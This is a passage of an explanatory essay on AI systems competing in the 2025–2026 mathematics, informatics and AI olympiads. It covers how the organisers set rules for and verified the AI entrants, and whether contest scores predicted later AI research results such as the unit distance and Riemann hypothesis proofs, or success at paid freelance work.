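RedNote and the technology company Huawei were the first to announce results, and both reported 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 students matched that score, according to The Standard. RedNote's system, dots-note-3.0, is the lightest of three models in its family, according to the journalist Richard Chen, and the company promised to release it openly. RedNote said its score came from the IMO's official judging. In its published remarks, Huawei described its system's abilities in different fields of mathematics but did not say who had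 marked the proofs.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of an official entry, NVIDIA's system. It scored 30, one point above the gold boundary. Three versions of one language model wrote 384 proofs for each problem. Two of the versions judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if it was judged complete and correct all 16 times. If none passed, the models used the criticisms from the judging to revise the most promising proofs, and the cycle began again. All three versions then marked the final candidates out of 7, and the proof with the highest average went to the IMO.

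The official graders gave full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Without those two points, the system would have had 28 points and a silver medal instead of gold. An outside marker without the official marking schemes could easily have given either proof a different score. The system's own judges put the total at about 32, and so did three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) that marked the proofs after the contest. Both panels overrated the proofs of Problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues think AI judges share this blind spot, which was discovered only because the proofs were officially graded.

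NVIDIA's system had the same time limit as the students, two sessions of 4.5 hours, but NVIDIA could use any number of chips. The run took about 4,800 chip-hours, equivalent to roughly 530 chips running throughout both sessions. That is about 800 chip-hours per problem. The third AIMO contest allowed a tenth of one chip-hour per problem, so NVIDIA's system used about 8,000 times as much chip time per problem, and its chips were newer and faster.

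Most of this was wasted, because all six submitted proofs were ready within 100 minutes of the start of their session and the search found nothing better before the deadline. NVIDIA kept the system running, and after nearly eight and a half hours it had a better answer to Problem 6. Mathematicians grading without the official marking scheme gave this answer 4 points, which would have raised the total to 33. NVIDIA has published its submitted proofs, trained models and code, and reported the computing it used, so readers can judge the result much better than they could from a score alone.

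The IMO has said very little in public. Its *News* page (2026) lists six items from May to July 2026, and none covers AI entrants or their scores, though one announces that OpenAI would give ChatGPT Pro subscriptions to gold medallists. The only evidence that the three scores are official is therefore what the companies have said. They are probably telling the truth about the marking, since the IMO could easily contradict them, but the organisers could settle the question by publishing a list of entrants and scores.

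Such a list would also show which entrants have not disclosed their scores. The known scores are 42, 42 and 30, all gold, and official grading does not make any lower scores public.

### The informatics olympiad's improvised rules

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) admitted AI companies in 2025 before it had rules for them. According to its committee minutes (IOI, 2025), the idea came up in sponsorship talks involving the president, the treasurer and a member of the technical committee. The International Committee, which runs the organisation, was not involved. When the committee met in Bolivia just before the contest, no company had signed an agreement, and only the company competing on site had a protocol.

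The committee wrote rules during the event. The company on site worked without internet access while IOI staff watched. Companies online started an hour after the students, and the IOI trusted them to follow the rules. Every system had the same time and submission limits as the students, and the IOI asked each company to disclose all human interaction with its system.

The IOI's publicity rules were unusually careful. Companies had to wait a week after the closing ceremony, get the IOI's approval for their wording and leave other AI companies out of their announcements. A company that took part on site could say IOI staff had verified that it had no meaningful human help, while one that took part online had to say that nobody had checked this.

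But the rules didn't oblige anyone to publish a result, although the IOI could block an announcement. The IOI's minutes don't include any AI system's score. The ban on mentioning competitors was presumably meant to prevent boasting, but it also made it harder for readers to compare systems.

National delegations were angry when they heard about the arrangement. IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025) record the president apologising to the General Assembly, the meeting of all the delegations, for not telling them. The president said one company was competing on site and four online, although the committee had earlier heard of only two online. Delegates from Mexico and Canada asked how much the companies were paying. Officials refused to give figures, though the treasurer told the committee the sums were substantial. The same minutes list OpenAI among the IOI's new sponsors, so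 it was paying the organisation whose rules it competed under. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Enters 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics* (2025) places OpenAI's models in the online track, which had no supervision.

In a show of hands, a solid majority of the delegations was "mostly okay" with going ahead with AI entrants the next day. After a longer discussion, 32 people supported the idea of an AI competition and one opposed it, and there was strong pressure to allow only on-site entries in future. The scientific committee, which is responsible for the problems, also recommended that the IOI officially accept only on-site results. It wanted companies to bring their own hardware so that the IOI could monitor and limit what they used. This would make the IOI the only student contest of the three to control entrants' computing as well as their time.

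The plans for 2026 moved slowly. At a meeting in Tashkent in February, the president said the intention was to hold an AI contest that August, and the secretary replied that the committee had not agreed to one. IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026) describe the mood as "cautious but open". The committee set up a working group and discussed charging AI entrants for extra costs. One member stressed the need for a clear plan by June. At least one system, which Ginsburg describes, did work on the problems during that summer's contest.

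### The AI olympiad's models track

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) has the most detailed rules of the four contests, and published them weeks before it began. Students in the olympiad write programs that train machine-learning models. In the AI Models Track, an AI system has to do the same on its own. It gets three tasks in each of two six-hour sessions and may submit up to 50 attempts per task.

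Companies can run their AI systems on any hardware, but the code a system submits runs on Kaggle, on a standard machine with one chip, with a target of under 30 minutes per run. This limits the computing resources used to run a solution but not those used to find it. A company could have hundreds of copies of its model work on one task and submit only the best 50 programs. To make this visible, IOAI expects entrants to publish the cost of their runs and the amount of text their models processed, and it uses these figures to help rank tied systems.

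IOAI's *AI Model Track* also restricts what people may type. An operator starts the system with a short prompt that IOAI supplies and, if the system stops, may enter only a second standard prompt telling it to continue. Companies that want an award must later give the jury a full record of the run, including times, tool use and any instructions that people wrote. The jury keeps these records confidential, so it can look for human help without exposing trade secrets. It can check much more than the IMO could in 2025, though a company could still cheat by editing its records.

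Only publicly available models are eligible for awards, because the jury has to be able to reproduce their results. A company can enter one private model, which is ranked but cannot win a medal. Under this rule, the experimental system that OpenAI used for the 2025 IMO would not have been eligible for an award.

IOAI also limits entrants' ability to hide poor results. An entrant can't withdraw once it has competed. It sees its scores privately and then has 48 hours to choose whether to appear under its own name or a pseudonym, but it can't win a medal under a pseudonym. Readers would therefore learn how many systems did badly, so selective reporting could no longer make success look more common than it is. A company could still use a pseudonym to hide its own failures.

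The published scores would still be of limited use. IOAI releases only each system's percentile among the AI entries. If five systems take part, the second-place system gets the same percentile whether it lost by one point or a hundred. A company also cannot work out how its system compares with the students, because IOAI reserves that comparison for itself and promises it only "in bounded form".

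The registration deadline moved from 15 July 2026 to 27 July. IOAI had reserved the right to update the rules before the event. The sessions were on 4 and 6 August. The timetable then allowed about six weeks for further submissions and checks, so the awards were due around late September. The track's own page mentions interest from several major AI laboratories but lists no entrants or scores.

### What organisers pay for this

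If ten AI companies each submit one proof per problem, they add 60 scripts to the nearly 4,000 that 666 students can produce, an increase of about 1.5%. Some of these scripts will be long or strangely written, and they arrive when the volunteer markers are busiest, but marking them would probably still be a modest burden for the IMO if it limited the number of entrants.

Running a programming contest requires supervision and equipment, and the volunteers at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) in Bolivia had little time to spare. Desk dividers did not arrive, so the volunteers built some from cardboard boxes the night before the first contest day. During the contest, the power failed for 20 minutes and the backup generator did not work. The technical committee had also built a way for AI systems to submit programs to the contest software. The scientific committee was interested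 in AI entrants but warned that they meant extra work, which would be worthwhile only if the IOI benefited very significantly.

The benefit to organisers is partly financial. The IOI's own income in 2024 was €23,800, while central sponsorship came to roughly €300,000 by early 2026, and two sponsors had recently withdrawn. The AI olympiad (IOAI) lets each organisation enter one model free, or two if it is a sponsor, and charges €25,000 for each further model, up to three in total. Entrants can also nominate someone to join the jury. IOAI's board and scientific committee keep the binding decisions, and software does the scoring, so a company's nominee could not easily change a result. The greater risk is that organisers who need the companies' money will write lenient rules, such as letting companies enter under a pseudonym. A public list of what each entrant paid would let outsiders judge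 this, but the IOI declined to provide one.

Keeping attention on the students is harder. In 2025 the IOI made AI entrants wait a week before announcing their results, and the AI olympiad planned to present its AI awards separately from the students' ceremony. IMO markers had also asked for a delay of at least a week in 2025, but at the IMO in Shanghai, news of perfect scores by AI systems was out by Wednesday, two days after the closing ceremony on Monday 20 July.

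AIMO has none of these difficulties, because it has no students to overshadow and software does the marking. A score of 46 on its problems helps show which open system did best under tight limits, but without student results for comparison, it doesn't show how many teenagers could have done the same.

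## Whether contest scores predict other abilities

When an AI system does well in a contest, people draw three conclusions that each need separate evidence: that the system can solve other problems of the same kind, that AI will soon do original research, and that AI will soon do useful paid work.

A model that does well in one contest can still do badly on problems that are only loosely similar. OpenAI's o3-mini was about level with the top 1% of students on the 2025 AIME but scored close to zero on that spring's USAMO, which asks for proofs. Students qualify for the USAMO partly through their AIME scores, and a student with o3-mini's AIME score would normally do far better on it. A year later the best models did well on both, but nobody could have predicted from the AIME score how long that would take.

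### A forecast with a deadline

After the 2025 IMO, Junehyuk Jung, a mathematics professor at Brown University and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, said AI was less than a year away from helping mathematicians solve open research problems. According to the South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, Jung thought a model able to solve hard reasoning problems in ordinary language could work with mathematicians. Kevin Buzzard thought this extrapolation from olympiad problems to research was unjustified.

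Jung's deadline fell in July 2026, and the main events on either side of it were these.

| Date | Event | Months after the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | An OpenAI model attempts a set of research problems called First Proof | 7 |
| May 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves Erdős's unit distance conjecture | 10 |
| July 2026 | Newspapers report an AI solution of the Jacobian conjecture | 12 |
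| October 2026 | OpenAI releases papers on 372 open problems, then a proof of the local smoothing conjecture | 15 |
| November 2026 | A mathematician working with Claude proves the Riemann hypothesis | 16 |

Jung presumably meant something bigger than small improvements to known results, which hardly amount to cracking a problem. If they do count, the forecast was true before Jung made it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a team that had tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 research problems by late May 2025. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight.

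In October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of Erdős's problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in print, as Live in the Future recounts. Contest organisers try hard to make sure that their problems are new, whereas a research problem is sometimes considered open only because nobody has noticed the answer.

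First Proof was a better test. The experts who set its problems had already solved them, including at least two that had been open for years. OpenAI says, based on experts' comments, that at least five of its model's proofs were probably correct. It adds that these problems differ from competition mathematics because they need complete arguments in specialised areas, which only experts can check.

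The unit distance result settled the forecast in Jung's favour two months before the deadline. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A plain square grid gives about 2n pairs, and a rescaled one gives a number that grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, with the maximum growing no faster than n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. According to OpenAI (2026), its model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for infinitely many n and a fixed δ above zero. Any such δ, however small, contradicts the conjecture. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

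The model worked alone, which goes beyond the collaboration Jung described. People chose the problem, and outside mathematicians, including Bloom, checked the proof and wrote a paper explaining it. A month earlier, Bloom had listed this conjecture among Erdős problems that showed how deep such questions could be. The Decoder reports that Bloom did not expect an AI to solve it so soon.

Larger results followed. The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, says that a wave can concentrate very strongly for a moment but can't stay that concentrated for long. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof in every dimension on 26 October 2026, with a version in Lean. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which human mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only in 2025.

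Work on the Riemann hypothesis shows how fast the position changed in 2026. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the "nontrivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to being solved than a week before. In October, OpenAI's model proved that no zero lies more than three-quarters of the way from the line to the edge of the strip known to contain the zeros. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof.

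Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. The certificate doesn't cover how much of the work was Claude's. Alpöge said the discovery came from "working with Claude", as quoted in Yates's *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). Torres's round-up, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), mentions months of repeated work guided by an expert. This is the closest match to the partnership Jung had in mind, although it came four months after the deadline.

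### Whether the medal was good evidence for the forecast

Jung correctly forecast the date, but that doesn't show that the inference Buzzard objected to was sound.

Buzzard doesn't dispute the outcome. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?*, an October 2026 post on the blog Buzzard runs, Buzzard wrote that language models were now solving hard problems "which humans could not". In November, introducing Taylor's guest post *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Buzzard admitted that its account of mathematical life in 2026 would have seemed unbelievable in 2024.

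In July 2025, the two disagreed about how easily a system could win gold while remaining useless for research. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that, before the IMO, an observer gave a 20% chance that AI would solve serious research problems within a year. Suppose also that gold was 80% likely if research success was that close, and 40% likely if it wasn't. After the gold medal, the observer should raise the 20% to 33%. If the 40% had been only 10%, the observer should raise the 20% to 67%.

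An AI system could plausibly do well at a mathematical olympiad without being able to do original research. An olympiad problem has a solution that a teenager can find in an hour or two with school mathematics, and the contestant knows that one exists. Most human gold medallists need years of further study before they can prove anything new.

But much of what human medallists lack is knowledge, and language models had already been trained on a large part of the research literature. They had lacked the ability to keep a long argument free of errors, and the five complete IMO proofs demonstrated that ability. The unit distance proof fits this explanation well. It solved a problem in elementary geometry with tools that specialists in algebraic number theory had known for years, but that few people working on the problem would have thought to try. With hindsight, the medal was better evidence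 about research ability than the comparison with teenagers suggested. However, one successful forecast isn't enough to establish how often such reasoning works.

The order of events also doesn't show that contest success led to research success, since both could have come from the same improvements. OpenAI's IMO system used much more test-time compute, both to reason for longer and to pursue many lines of thought at once. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI again used a general-purpose reasoning model, and afterwards measured how its success rate varied with test-time compute. Scientific American describes a prompt for another open problem with instructions to split the work among up to 64 agents. A company that gets better at running many long attempts will probably improve at both contests and research, even if neither helps the other. AlphaEvolve's results came before the gold medals,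 which also suggests that research progress did not depend on them.

The companies' choice of targets is another shared cause, because if they spend heavily on one field, they will tend to make progress on its exams and its open problems at about the same time. In *Reports of my death have been exaggerated* (2026), the mathematician Sarah Hart argues that AI companies chose mathematics because people regard it, like chess before it, as the ultimate intellectual challenge, so success would impress investors. She doesn't offer documents to support this claim about their motives.

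### What research success leaves out

The best models of 2026 solve nearly every problem on an olympiad paper, but a much smaller share of open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's release of 6 October. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, and the release covered 372 of them. The company described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is roughly 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. It said it had settled special cases of another 27%. Of the 372, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level.

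Six per cent is a remarkably high rate for problems that had defeated specialists, at a cost that Leech and colleagues estimated very roughly at $100 to $1,000 each. It also shows why a contest score can't stand in for a research success rate. Exam organisers choose problems that somebody can solve in the time allowed, while an open problem may need an idea that nobody has had or may have no solution. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, suggested another difference to Scientific American. Experts and students may pay less attention to a problem that is known for being hard, so some "hard" open problems turn out to have easy solutions. Solving those is weaker evidence of deep reasoning by a model than the problems' reputation would suggest.

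Research also involves choosing questions and explaining the answers. Buzzard observes that the deepest AI proofs have usually come with a badly written paper or none, so readers can be sure that a theorem is true without learning where the new ideas are. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, gave the example of elliptic curves, equations that mathematicians classify partly by a number called the rank. The people who found a curve of rank 29 also explained it geometrically, but the newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came as equations with no explanation, and in Scholze's view mathematicians learned nothing from them. Bloom was more positive about the unit distance proof, giving "a moderated yes" on whether it had taught mathematicians something new. Olympiads don't test the ability to explain new ideas, since the markers already understand the problem.

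### Paid work came later

The best measure of useful work for this purpose is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for. Judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the human professional's. Three months after the IMO gold medals, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

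That agent was not one of the gold-medal systems, which their developers had not released. A fairer comparison is with GPT-5, a public model of the same period. It came within three points of a bronze medal in MathArena's test on the IMO problems, at a time when no agent on the index could match a freelancer more than one time in 40.

The index then rose quickly. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. The 2025 medals were a correct sign that AI would get better at freelance work, but not of how soon. Anyone who concluded from them that this would happen within months was wrong that autumn, but had a much better case a year later.

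By then, contest scores no longer helped to tell the models apart. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score about 21% on the index, half the score of Fable 5.2. Several older models had already scored 41 or 42 out of 42 on the 2026 IMO, so another olympiad could hardly have shown a difference that large.

Contest problems leave out much of what makes a project difficult. The problem statement contains everything a contestant needs, a correct answer exists, and the contestant can often tell when they have found it. A freelancer has to work out what the client wants from an incomplete brief, handle files in several formats, and deliver work the client will accept, which one corrupted file can prevent even if all the reasoning was sound.

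Programming allows a more direct comparison because writing code is both the contest skill and part of the job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

A simple calculation suggests how this can happen. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of the time needed for a release, and that testing, review and deciding what to build take the other 60%. (These shares are invented.) If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, each release takes 60% + 40%/2.8, or about 74%, of the original time. The team can then make about 35% more releases. Even if writing the code took no time, releases would rise by only 67%. An agent that could also test and review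 code could raise releases further, but a Codeforces round doesn't measure those abilities.

The release figures don't count everything of value. A release might contain more features than before, and some useful code is used only inside the company that wrote it. The weak growth in downloads is some evidence against a large gain that the figures miss, though people may take time to find new software.

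### What correlations between tests can show

Models with high contest scores usually do well on other tests, so contest scores are some evidence of other abilities. For example, models' scores on ArXivMath and FrontierMath match closely, though both tests are mathematical.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI compared scores across a wider range of benchmarks. One common factor ran through the scores, so a model that was good at one thing tended to be good at everything. The next largest pattern separated models strong at agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, from models strong at mathematics and vision. Anthropic's Claude models of that time were the clearest example of the agentic type, hence the title. Olympiad scores may therefore be a poor guide to performance on paid freelance projects, which are agentic tasks.

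The common factor is also less informative than it looks. Newer models are usually larger and better trained than older ones, so almost any two abilities will rise together over time. Suppose there are six models, three from each of two years.

| Model | Year | Contest score | Work score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 20 | 12 |
| B | 2024 | 30 | 6 |
| C | 2024 | 40 | 12 |
| D | 2026 | 70 | 42 |
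| E | 2026 | 80 | 36 |
| F | 2026 | 90 | 42 |

The correlation between contest and work scores is 0.93 across all six models but exactly zero within each year. Despite the high overall correlation, a buyer choosing among D, E and F would learn nothing about their work scores from their contest scores. To find out whether contest scores predict work scores better than age and size alone do, a researcher has to compare models of the same age and size, and few tests include enough of them.

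A correlation like this can still give a reasonable first guess at how well a new model would do on freelance projects, provided its developer trained it in much the same way as the earlier models. The correlation can't show that raising the contest score would raise the work score, which a company would need to know before spending money on olympiad training. An experiment could test this by training one copy of a model on contest problems and another on something else for the same cost, then comparing them on work. Once every leading model scores above 95%, their contest scores hardly vary, so the scores can't correlate strongly with anything.

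### Gold as a signpost

Even if a contest score measures only contest skill, the date when an AI first reaches a gold-medal score can still test people's ideas about how fast AI is improving, if they stated their expectations in advance, as several people did.

In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about AI risk, were arguing about whether AI progress would be gradual or abrupt, and looked for a prediction they disagreed on. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a similar question in a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, gave 2.3%, and experts in the field gave 8.6%.

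All of these forecasts were too low, but they support only modest conclusions. Gold in 2025 favours Yudkowsky's 16% over Christiano's 8% by a factor of two, and over the superforecasters' 2.3% by a factor of seven. If no system had reached gold, the result would have favoured Christiano over Yudkowsky by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one. A factor of two is about as much evidence as a single toss of heads gives that a coin is two-headed rather than fair, which is too little to settle an argument about the future of AI.

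The result also surprised people close to the work. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's effort, had told executives to expect bronze or silver, according to TBPN Digest (2025). Outsiders who also underestimated the result were therefore not necessarily careless.

How much a surprising contest result should change other forecasts depends on how closely the abilities are linked. Forecasters who had underestimated AI progress in mathematics by several years had reason to expect earlier research results, and those came. They had less reason to move up their forecasts for freelance work by the same amount, and such forecasts would have looked too early at first, given the 2.5% result in October 2025.

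There is little evidence that the medal itself affected finances or policy. Fortune (2026) dates the start of the rapid run of AI results in mathematics to the 2025 IMO, but the calls for new rules that followed were mainly about research. In June 2026, 16 researchers from 15 universities published the Leiden Declaration, which asks mathematicians to set standards for transparency, credit and peer review. In September, a group of senior mathematicians that includes three Fields medallists asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. They were responding to news that OpenAI had many unpublished results, and a school-level contest is unlikely to have prompted the same request.

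A signpost also fails if people stop accepting it once a machine reaches it. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have agreed to panic when AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Aaronson complains that people now say nobody ever doubted AI could do the latest thing it has done, and then name another achievement that would really change their minds. The complaint is fair when it is aimed at people who made the earlier promise. But some people never accepted the signpost, and others may have since found good reasons to think it measures less than they had believed. Chess is the standard example. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, but its program could do nothing except play chess.

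In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), the journalist Kai Williams asks whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a warning of dangerously advanced AI. As with the medal, the answer depends on an argument that links one ability to another, in this case proving theorems with an expert's help to doing harm in the world.

### Aiming at the contest

A test can be a good sign of wider ability when nobody trains for it, but training for it can raise the score without improving the wider ability. Suppose that models scoring 60 on a contest have usually scored 30 on a test of useful work, and models scoring 80 have usually scored 40. A developer trains a model that scores 60 on olympiad problems until it scores 80 on the contest, and changes nothing else. Based on the old pattern, a reader would expect the model to score 40 on useful work, but it would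 still score 30. Familiarity with the type of problem is enough to cause this, even if no answers have leaked.

OpenAI's 2025 result carried this risk, because a small team had worked towards that summer's IMO. General methods, which the company said it used, can still produce a specialised system, as Andy Jiang pointed out at the time. Better evidence would be the same unchanged model's score on tasks picked by someone outside the company.

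Later results support OpenAI's claim indirectly. The company says the model that produced the unit distance proof was not trained specifically for mathematics or directed at that problem, and that the proof came up during a wider test on Erdős's problems. If so, the model's skill was not limited to olympiad technique. But this was a new model, ten months after the IMO, so it shows that OpenAI could build a general system by May 2026, while the range of the July 2025 system remains unknown.

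Open problems can become targets in the same way. Most results in OpenAI's October release took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, with no special effort on any one problem. An exception was the result that kept the zeros away from the edges of the strip, which OpenAI says did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more computing. Alpöge spent months on the Riemann hypothesis. Those two theorems are as true as the others, but they show what a company can achieve when it decides that one problem matters. The 6% is a better guide to what a mathematician with a subscription can expect to achieve in an afternoon.
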